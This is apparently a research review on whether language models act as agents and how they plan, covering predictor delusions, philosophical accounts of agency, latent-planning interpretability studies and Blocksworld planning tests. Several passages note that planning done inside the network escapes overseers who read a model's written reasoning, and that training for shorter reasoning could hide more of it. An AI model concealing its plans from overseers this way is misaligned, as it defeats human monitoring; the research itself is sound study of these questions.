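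If a scaffold runs a character's commands, a file that the character deletes is gone, whether or not the network itself had a goal. But whether it did affects how developers can prevent the next deletion. If the goal belongs to the character, developers can change it by changing the text or the evidence about who the character is, and the goal may not carry over to the next document. If the network has a goal of its own, giving it a nicer character may make it more polite without changing that goal.

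The questioner is therefore partly right that agency is present after pretraining. Base models can produce goal-directed behaviour, but the evidence doesn't show that they have goals that persist from one document to another.

### What goes wrong when a predictor acts

Douglas and colleagues describe two reasons why a perfect predictor of agents can still be a poor agent, and neither goes away with a larger network or more data of the same kind.

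The first is that a predictor can treat its own actions as evidence. Imagine a trader who always knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A network is trained on records of the trades and their results, but not on what the trader knew. Half of the records show a profitable purchase and half show a profitable sale. The network correctly learns that the trader buys half the time and always makes money. When somebody uses it to trade, it also buys half the time, but without the trader's knowledge it makes money on only half of its trades. Yet after each trade it predicts a profit with certainty, because in the records the trader's decision reliably indicated which way the stock would move. Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem in 2021 and called it an auto-suggestive delusion.

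Douglas and colleagues suggest that language models make up facts partly for this reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has to name the author of a physics paper and gives "Maxwell" a probability of 20%, and the program happens to sample that name. People who name an author in writing usually know who it was. If they are right 95% of the time, the model will continue as if it were 95% sure, even though the name came from a random draw.

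The other problem is undue caution, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. They illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence loses.

Now suppose that a network learns from players who choose at random. Of those who start with a diamond, only a quarter go on to play two more, so they win a quarter of their games. Those who start with a heart win half. Among winning games, the share that started with a diamond is

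(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3

If we ask the network to play as a winner would, it therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. This is the right prediction about the random players, but a bad way for the network to play. After a diamond, it would always continue correctly, because every winning game that began with a diamond did. A diamond is therefore its best opening, but it usually starts with a heart because the random players would make mistakes after a diamond that the network wouldn't make.

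Training the network on its own winning games fixes this. In the first round, it opens with a diamond a third of the time and wins all of those games. It wins half of the games it opens with a heart, so diamonds make up half of its winning openings. That share rises to two thirds after another round of training, then to four fifths, and keeps approaching one. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal strategy if the network starts with some chance of taking every possible action.

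Both results were checked on small networks. In one experiment, a network learned from experts who knew the code of a padlock with fifteen switches, five of which had a new setting in every game. The network had no access to those five settings, but it still predicted that the padlock would open once it had flipped the switches. Retraining on its own attempts reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining had mainly reduced how much the network overestimated its own success. A network that learned only from random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

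In the other experiment, researchers trained a network on every possible game of noughts and crosses, then had it play against an opponent that moved at random. When they asked it for winning moves and let it go first, it scored 0.71, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83.

These problems mostly arose when people built agents by prompting a predictor. Developers now routinely train models on their own attempts, as the K2 Team did with its specialist models. Midtraining may also help, because trajectories record what an agent saw and thought, and so leave out less of what its decisions depended on. The card game is still somewhat relevant to the questioner's idea that reinforcement learning releases an ability rather than creating it. The network could already play three diamonds, and retraining only got it to start.

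### Acting well and predicting badly

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. The tuned models were worse at predicting text in all nine collections tested, including web pages, news and even conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text they were supposed to have learned to write. They still did worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection. If agency were simply there in a base model, we might expect developers to be able to bring it out without damaging the model's predictions.

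The tuned models were very good at predicting their own output. They gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that, on average, 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt contained the same ten-token phrase. Several such phrases often appeared in the same order, with varied text in between.

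Li and colleagues suggest that this may be necessary for acting well. An agent carrying out a long plan has to rely on what it will do later, so it has to make its own future behavior predictable. A predictor of other people's text should stay as uncertain as the text requires. If so, some conflict between acting and predicting is unavoidable.

The experiments support this idea only weakly. Repeated phrases could also come from training that rewards a narrow style raters like. The results also fit the character view quite well, because a network that has settled on one Assistant should be worse at predicting everybody else, including other companies' assistants. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and were tuned lightly by the standards of late 2026, when developers reward models for completing long tasks as well as for pleasing readers, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current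 models. The study does show that post-training can change a model more deeply than a good prompt would, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that post-training only brings out what was already there.

### Whether the goals are the model's own

Some philosophers would say that none of this makes a language model an agent, even when it completes its tasks. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) takes its standard for agency from theories that tie the mind to a living body. Its example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium continually produces its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. This gives it norms, because sugar helps to keep it going and poison doesn't. It adjusts its movements according to those norms, so the bacterium, not the current, is the source of what it does.

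Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model doesn't produce or maintain itself, since people and machines do that for it. Its norms come from a loss function someone else chose, and nothing happens to it if it fails. It also waits for a prompt, though they qualify this point because the model's output returns to it as input and a good scaffold can let it direct much of what follows. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself. They call such a model a "library-that-talks".

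They accept that the answer depends on one's theory of mind. Someone who thinks minds are systems that draw inferences from representations of the world can easily call a language model an agent. One piece of their evidence is also out of date. They wrote in 2024 that a model never realises its mistakes unless somebody asks, but models trained to reason in writing now often stop and correct themselves.

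*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about moral responsibility. We blame somebody who deliberately deceives us, but not somebody who hurts us during an epileptic seizure, because only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment. Keshet argues that an agent can make a commitment only if its thoughts mean something to the agent itself and it can regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models are like this, and that the models can't regard their actions as their own. He concludes that responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use them.

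His argument that random sampling is no evidence of agency is persuasive. A model's answers to the same prompt vary only because a program draws random numbers, though the variation can look like choice. If the program always took the most probable token, the answers would stop varying, and nobody would conclude that the network had lost an ability to choose.

Keshet's account of training is less convincing. He argues that models learn only statistical patterns because they are trained to predict text, and meaning and truth aren't part of that objective. Andreas's encyclopedia is a small counterexample. The network wasn't given the idea of a writer, but it learned to represent different kinds of writer because doing so improved its predictions. This doesn't show that the representation meant anything to the network, which is Keshet's main concern. Keshet also writes that developers don't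 use sampling in training. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own sampled outputs.

These objections have almost no effect on two of the questions about agency, whether a system can act on the world and whether its behaviour serves a goal, because neither depends on whether the goal is the system's own. A chess engine, for example, meets none of the philosophers' conditions but still beats almost anyone who plays it. On the question of what is inside the system, the philosophers ask for more than the probes in the maze experiment could find, because a map in the network's activations needn't mean anything to the network. Their arguments are relevant to whether we should blame a model or owe it anything.

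### Feedback from the model's own actions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, offers a more practical account of what a pretrained model lacks. In this theory, a creature constantly predicts what it is about to sense. When a prediction is wrong, the creature can either change it or act to make it come true. For example, somebody reaching for a cup predicts the feel of the handle, and their arm moves until they feel it. Barandiaran and Almendros consider the theory fairly compatible with their own, though they note that others have raised severe objections to equating the two.

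A network in pretraining has only the first option, since its predictions can't change the document. On this view, the network lacks feedback from its own actions, which comes in degrees. Sampling provides a little, a scaffold provides more, and reinforcement learning also lets the results change the network itself. This fits the finding by Douglas and colleagues that their trader and card player made mistakes because they treated their own actions as somebody else's, and that training on their own actions corrected this.

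Feedback isn't enough to make something an agent, though, because a thermostat has it too. A thermostat responds to the temperature it helped produce, but it can't plan, for example by turning the heating off now because of something that will happen in an hour.

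## Planning inside the network before text is written

The questioner on LessWrong supposed that weak planning was one of the things limiting a base model's agency. A model could write a plan down as text and read it back in later forward passes, or it could work out where a passage is going within its activations, without writing the plan down. Researchers call the second kind latent planning. It also matters for safety, because people who supervise a model by reading its written reasoning wouldn't see a latent plan.

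Pretraining can favor planning even though the network only has to predict the next token, because that token sometimes depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right next word is "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". A network that looks ahead will predict such words a little better than one that doesn't.

### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a network as doing latent planning only if it plans both forward and backward. In forward planning, a representation inside the network causes it to write a particular word or idea later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned word or idea.

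Their example of a case that doesn't count as planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the network would have written "is" even without the representation, so the representation didn't affect the word leading up to "Austin".

Many earlier studies used an easier test, training a probe to read a future word from the network's activations and treating success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though adding two each time takes no plan. Probes also pick up information that the network never uses. The map that Arghal and colleagues' probes found in the maze experiment may be an example.

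A better test is to change the representation and see whether and how the text changes. Researchers can delete the representation, strengthen it or swap it for another, which is often called steering. They first have to find it among thousands of numbers, called activations, so they commonly train a second network to break these down into features. Ideally, each feature is a pattern that responds to one idea, such as rabbits or words that end in "-ight".

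### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025 a team at Anthropic tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller chat models. They asked for a rhyming couplet starting with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The couplet alone doesn't show whether the model improvised a sensible line about hunger and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or settled on "rabbit" first and wrote the line to end there.

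The team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The change in the last word meets the condition for forward planning. The middle of the line also changed. "Like a starving" suits a rabbit but not a habit, and the team traced the choice of "like" partly to the "rabbit" features, which makes this an example of backward planning.

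The researchers could also insert a planned word of their own. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model normally wrote a line ending in "night". When they switched on a feature for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but makes sense. Across 25 poems, with "rabbit" and "green" as the inserted words, the model ended its line on the inserted word 70% of the time.

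Suppressing the signal for a planned word gives better evidence of planning than inserting one, because it removes something the network had produced by itself. Inserting a strong signal shows that the network can write towards a word, but not that it normally does. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also studied a single closed model after post-training, so the result is weak evidence about base models.

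A smaller model completed the same couplet without planning the rhyme. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where features for the sound of "grab it" combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to". The rhyme was still good, so we can't infer from a good rhyme that a model planned it.

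The same model did seem to plan when writing some computer code. Nainani and colleagues looked at 60 short programming problems that it could solve. One was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python, this can be written as "sorted(marks", followed by a comma and an instruction containing the number 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

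Their method can probably mistake an association for a plan. In another problem, the earliest feature they labelled as planning was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" near the start of the prompt, and it seems unlikely that the model was already planning a formula there. They also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version, which still solved the problems that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. Because the base model did plan, though less effectively, they concluded that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

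### An accountant and one dog

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size, using Alibaba's Qwen-3 family of open models. Their simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". Every model did well when the answer was "a", which is much more common. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Larger models chose "an" more often when it was right, but only the model with 14 billion parameters did so more than 80% of the time.

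A second test made it less likely that the smaller models just didn't know the word "accountant". Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number. Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

Inside the networks, the researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the models wrote "a" or "an". Deleting these features made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the features by five made it do so far more often, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference when the correct answer was "a", presumably because a model that writes "a" by default doesn't need to plan.

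One objection is that the network may process "an accountant" as a single long word, which would not require looking ahead. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in "is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible. They also tested whether the "accountant" features just promote "an" directly. When they froze the other features, leaving only direct effects, the results were much weaker, so part of the influence runs through intermediate features that determine the article.

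This is convincing evidence of planning, but the plan is only one word long. The example also shows why pretraining may teach planning slowly. The training text supplies "an" whether or not the network predicted it, so failing to plan raises the loss on that one token and doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may face more pressure to plan when they have to continue from their own output, as they do in reinforcement learning.

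### Two measures of planning in couplets

Rhyming requires planning further ahead, and two studies of it seem to contradict each other. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found hardly any backward planning in couplets. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found it in all 23 models they tested. The models came from four families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and nearly all of them came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version.

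Both groups could change the rhyme in advance. To steer a model, Maar and colleagues took the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. After a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering, it favoured "sun and rain" over "every trick". In most of the models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the normal rhyme did without steering. Hanna and Ameisen got a weaker effect by turning individual rhyme features up and down. Their larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the largest.

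The disagreement is about whether the words before the rhyme lead up to it. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and had the model fill it in. For example, the model saw only "And stood for years, enduring sun and". All 23 models supplied a word that rhymed with the end of the hidden line, such as "rain" to rhyme with "pain", more often than chance, which means the second line had been leading up to the rhyme.

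The topic of the first line could explain part of this without any planning. A first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about birds likely, and that line may well end in "sing" anyway. But steered lines scored nearly as well as normal ones, even though their first lines were on topics that suited a different rhyme. The steering had evidently changed the words leading up to the last one, as well as the last word itself.

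Hanna and Ameisen ran a harder test. They kept the first line and continued steering the model towards the new rhyme, such as "rain", while it completed two versions of the second line. One version had been started with steering ("enduring sun and") and the other without ("enduring every"). If steering had made the model prepare for the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from the first version. In their couplets, it did so about equally often from both.

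| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they changed the rhyme | Turned individual rhyme features up and down | Added an average difference between two rhymes |
| What the model saw when it chose the last word | Both lines, with steering still on | The second line alone, with no steering |
| What counted as backward planning | The steered line suits the new rhyme better than the original line does | The line leads to its rhyme more often than chance |
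| Result | Little, with a slight improvement in the larger models | Some in all 23 models, and more in larger ones |

Steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme regardless of the line it is given, which could hide a small benefit from the line itself. Hanna and Ameisen also say their method misses a fair number of rhyme features. On the other hand, Maar and colleagues' test is easy to pass because it only requires beating chance. A model passes if it starts preparing for the rhyme only two or three words before the end of the line.

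That may be roughly what happens. Hanna and Ameisen found that the rhyme has little effect on most of the second line a Qwen-3 model writes. Near the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of verse cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. In a small minority of couplets, they also found features for a specific word, such as "night", which made the model write a whole phrase like "in the night". Maar and colleagues traced the mechanism in one Gemma model to two attention heads, the parts of the network that fetch information from earlier tokens. These heads read the end of the first line throughout, but usually affected the output only towards the end of the second. Both groups seem to have found short-range preparation, but they differ over how much of it to call planning.

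The results for "a" and "an" can be reconciled in a similar way. Maar and colleagues could shift the article in all 23 models by steering at the question mark of a question with an answer such as "an eye" or "a heart". Hanna and Ameisen tested models without steering and found that only the largest reliably chose the correct article. Small models probably have the mechanism, but it is too weak to overcome their tendency to write "a".

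The base models planned too, so pretraining alone can produce latent planning. This is the result that matters most for the questioner's first claim. But instruction-tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and generally scored higher on the measures of planning. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that a model trained to act makes its own future output more predictable.

### Where the rhyme is stored

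Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to keep its plan at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and were more accurate in larger models. The signal was specific to the poems, since in ordinary prose a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

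Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used the rhyme information the probes had found. They ran a model on a couplet whose first line ended in "fright" and copied in activations from a run where it ended in "fear". If the copied activations held the plan, the second line should rhyme with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". Copying the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in nearly all the models, but copying them at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the rhyme changed up to 63% of the time. In the other models, copying at the line break had almost no effect, although the probes had found the rhyme there.

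In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the figures are uncertain (the 63% could be as low as 48% or as high as 78%), but the difference between Gemma and the other models is large.

Most of these models seem to look back at the word "fright" when they produce the rhyme. This can still count as forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because a representation at an earlier word causes a later one. But it involves little planning, like writing a line and then glancing up the page to check what it has to rhyme with. This is why the condition about the words in between is important.

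### Looking ahead while reasoning

Planning a rhyme means looking only about eight tokens ahead. Models that reason in writing before they answer may produce thousands of tokens, and it would be useful to know whether they start with a plan. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the next few tokens, the total length and the final answer from the activations at each point in the reasoning. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

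One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a list. The model writes out its count as it goes. With three digits of the list still to count, the probe for the smaller model predicted the answer correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy was 51% with either two digits or one left, and 97% once the model had counted them all. The probes also predicted the length of the reasoning badly, except on tasks where a longer question needs a longer answer. In the smaller model, the correct token was among a probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often further ahead.

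On general-knowledge questions, the probes often found an answer very early. Xu, Yu and colleagues think this early answer is a rough impression rather than the result of a plan, because it was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to reply without reasoning. They could still use it to skip the written reasoning whenever the early signal showed high confidence. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning this way on 16.2% of one set of common-sense questions, and its average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

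They conclude that language models are short-sighted planners. The counting task is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a probe for the answer tests whether the model has already computed it, not whether the model has a plan for computing it. Someone about to count a jar of coins has a plan but doesn't know whether the total will be odd. The poor predictions of later tokens and of length are better evidence, though they also depend on what a probe can find.

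### The star-graph task

Puzzles give a cleaner measure of how many steps a network can plan without writing anything. Suppose a model gets a list of links between numbered places: 8–9, 5–7, 2–8, 1–4, 5–2 and 7–1. It has to travel from 5 to 9 and must immediately reply with the first stop. The links form two branches, 5–2–8–9 and 5–7–1–4, so the answer is 2. The model can't tell this from the links near the start, since 2 and 7 each have one link to 5 and one link onwards. It has to trace the route within one forward pass, most easily backwards from 9 to 8 to 2.

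Researchers call this a star graph because the branches spread out from a centre. The example takes three steps, and longer branches take more. With two branches of equal length, guessing is right half the time, so doing reliably better than that is evidence of planning.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models, each on graphs of a single depth, and gave them only the right answer, not the route. They credited a model with a depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of branches. A tiny transformer (the type of network behind all the models here) with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters managed three steps but failed completely at four. Giving it 16 or 32 layers didn't help. After training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. They couldn't train GPT-5.4, a much stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2026, so they put three solved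 examples in its prompt instead. With its written reasoning turned off, it reached seven steps with the examples and five without them.

So a vast increase in scale added very few steps, but it did help with the number of branches. The tiny transformer failed with ten branches even at three steps, while trained language models handled this easily.

### Finding a method and carrying it out

Other research makes these limits look surprisingly low. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graph searches of up to 20 steps, with each length equally common. A six-layer network learned to solve them almost perfectly in a single pass. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis describe this result as reaching a depth of 15 steps or more.

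Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the network did it. For every place on the map, the network keeps a record of the other places reachable from it. Each layer joins these records. If 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 is reachable from 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1. Joining two routes of equal length doubles the distance, so the length of the routes the network can find can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

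Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that this kind of growth is possible in general. For any *k* of at least three, a transformer with *k* layers can look ahead

1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

steps. With eight layers this comes to 33. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist if the network is wide enough for the graph, but not that training will find them at that depth. Even so, it makes the tiny transformer's failure at four steps look like a problem with how it learned, and not with what a network of its kind can do.

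Xu, Jettkant and Ruis explain the gap by distinguishing between discovering a method and executing it. When a network learns only from eight-step graphs, training doesn't reinforce a partly correct method, because a network that traces seven steps correctly but gets the last one wrong gives an answer no better than a guess. In their runs, the networks first learned to name any place next to the start, then either jumped suddenly to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training examples. A network trained on mixed depths can learn the method on short graphs and then repeat it more times on longer ones.

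Their other results support this. None of the language models they trained on graphs of six, seven or eight steps did better than guessing, yet Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-step graphs, beat guessing at eight steps. Discovery also seems to depend partly on luck. At five steps, GPT-4o learned the graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but not those with four, even though four is unlikely to be harder than five.

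| System | How it learned | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | Trained from scratch on one depth | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pretrained, then trained on one depth | 4 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Pretrained, then trained on one depth | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B, tested beyond its training | Pretrained, then trained on five steps | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
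| Six-layer transformer of Saparov and colleagues | Trained from scratch on mixed depths | At least 15 |
| Qwen models that write out the route | Pretrained, then trained to trace it in text | 20, the most tried |

The comparison is inexact because Saparov and colleagues used a different kind of graph, trained their network on hundreds of millions of examples, and let every token draw on every other, whereas tokens in an ordinary language model can draw only on earlier ones. They also found that networks had more trouble learning as the graphs got larger, and adding parameters didn't fix this.

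Real pretraining falls somewhere between the two experiments. Human text contains problems of every difficulty, which should help a network build up from easy cases. But long searches are probably rare in it. When Saparov and colleagues trained a network on ordinary random graphs, where long searches are also rare, it did badly even at depths it had seen. GPT-5.4 still stopped at seven after all of its pretraining and post-training, so its training didn't give it enough practice at this sort of search to go further. Models may look further ahead in tasks such as programming, which offer more clues along the way than a star graph does. Newer models may also do better.

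The limit disappears when the model can write out the intermediate steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained the Qwen models to list the route back from the destination, which in the small example would be "9 8 2". The models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved even 20-step graphs almost perfectly. Writing down each stop makes the task easier because the model then only has to find the one link that leads on from the number it has just written.

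The questioner was therefore right that language models are weak at planning, if this means planning within the network. But this weakness limits a model mainly when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning first. The weakness also helps anyone who wants to supervise models by reading their reasoning, since a model that has to write out a complicated plan can't easily hide it.

However, training can move some of the written steps back inside the network. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught the tiny transformer to write out whole routes, then removed the written steps one at a time until only the answer was left. On graphs with two branches, it could then plan six steps without writing them out, twice as many as it had learned to plan on its own, but it failed at four steps on graphs with more branches. Developers who reward models for reasoning in fewer words could be doing something similar,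 perhaps unintentionally.

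## Planning written out as text

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Writing out the route let the Qwen models solve 20-step star graphs, but until late 2024 no language model seemed able to use a chain of thought to plan well on standard tests.

### How written steps add computation

A forward pass sends the text through a fixed number of layers, say 80. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so no chain of dependent steps can be longer than 80, however long the text is. Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass reads the token at its first layer, so a result that took 80 layers to compute becomes a starting point for 80 more. After 100 written tokens, a computation could in principle have run through 8,000 layers in sequence.

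Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what a transformer can compute. Their results assume a slightly idealised transformer and some widely believed conjectures about computation. A transformer that answers immediately can't always tell whether a set of one-way links leads from A to B. Letting it write a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input's length hardly helps. If the number of steps can grow with the square of the length, the transformer can solve every problem of this kind. If it can grow as any polynomial, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, transformers can carry out any computation a computer can, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*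 (2026).

As with the proof about graph search, none of this shows that pretraining finds the right parameters.

### A small Blocksworld problem

In Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, a hand rearranges coloured blocks on a table. It holds one block at a time, and can lift a block or put another on it only if nothing is already on top of it. Suppose red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to put orange on red.

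| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Lift yellow off orange | The hand holds yellow, and orange is clear |
| Put yellow on the table | The hand is empty, and orange and red are clear |
| Pick up orange | The hand holds orange, and red is clear |
| Put orange on red | Orange is on red, which is on blue |

The third action is legal only because of the first two. To choose it from the starting position alone, a network has to work out the effects of both. If the text already contains the state after the second action, the network only has to check that the hand is empty and orange is clear. Each new line takes a similar amount of work, so a plan can get much longer without much more work per pass.

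Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-4 this problem in *PlanBench*. The model's plan worked, but it took six actions instead of four because it needlessly moved the red block to the table.

### Kambhampati's argument

PlanBench came from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and the best-known critic of the idea that language models can plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a model takes the same time to produce each token, however much work the problem needs. If we ask a model for a yes or no on whether a theorem follows from a set of premises, it answers just as quickly when the problem is extremely hard, so it can't be working the answer out.

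Kambhampati thinks that models do what he calls approximate retrieval rather than planning, rebuilding a likely answer word by word from similar text in their training data. This can produce a sensible wedding plan, because nobody checks whether each step is possible given the ones before it. It fails when the steps interfere with one another, as they do in Blocksworld.

The group tested this by replacing the names of the actions and objects with misleading words or random strings, while leaving the rules unchanged. A conventional planning program isn't affected, since it only manipulates symbols. A model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

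Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested the early GPT models on both versions, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, added later models. Each of the 600 problems had three to five blocks and could be solved in 16 actions or fewer. The prompts included one solved example for the first three models in the table and none for the last two.

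| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | 0% |
| InstructGPT | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

People would probably find the disguised problems harder too, so a drop doesn't prove that a model was retrieving. But the drops were very large for models before o1-preview, and even with instructions for translating the disguised words back into ordinary ones, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems.

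Writing out the steps made little difference. One prompt in the 2023 experiments included an example that gave the state before each action, the reason the action was legal and the state afterwards, much like the table of moves above. With this prompt, GPT-4 solved 35.6% of the ordinary problems and 9% of the disguised ones. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score to about 20%. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, would attribute this improvement to better retrieval.

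### Pairing a model with a checker

Kambhampati's group still saw a use for language models in planning. They proposed LLM-Modulo, a system in which the model suggests a plan and an ordinary program checks it. For Blocksworld, the program simulates the actions in order and reports any that break the rules. If the plan fails, the system adds this report to the prompt and the model tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass the check.

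With up to 15 rounds of this, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane. A checker can reject bad plans, but the model still has to produce a good one, and in the disguised Blocksworld the success rate reached only about 10%.

Asking the model to check its own plans worked badly. In a related test, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It did worse when it reviewed its own answers than when it gave its first answer, because it sometimes rejected correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

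Kambhampati and colleagues also complained that enthusiasts for AI agents confused acting with planning. A model that can call a booking service won't necessarily call it at the right point when planning a trip. This is a fair warning about agents built on 2023 models.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first model in these tests trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It solved nearly all of the original Blocksworld problems, but only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions. The group also gave it 100 problems that they had made impossible. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

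Models from 2025 and 2026 do far better on much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 actions. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that had won one track of the competition. Scorpion Maidu had half an hour per task on an ordinary processor.

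Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. GPT-5 fell to 152 solved tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains from their structure, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, so it may have remembered how to solve those. It never identified the other four domains, yet it solved 134 of their disguised tasks, only seven fewer than with the ordinary names. Remembering familiar puzzles doesn't explain that result very well.

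Reasoning models still do poorly on harder planning tests. *LexiCon* (2025) adds constraints on what may happen on the way to the goal. It tested five reasoning models, including GPT-5 and o3, and with ten constraints most of the five found no valid plan for the majority of problems.

As Kambhampati says, a model spends constant time on each token, but it can write more tokens for a harder problem, so the time it spends on the whole answer isn't fixed. His group replied in 2024 that a chain of thought changes the prompt or the training. That's true, but a model that writes its own chain of thought still produces the plan itself. The claim about retrieval fitted the models of its time fairly well but fits the best current ones poorly, although they still do better when the names in a problem are familiar.

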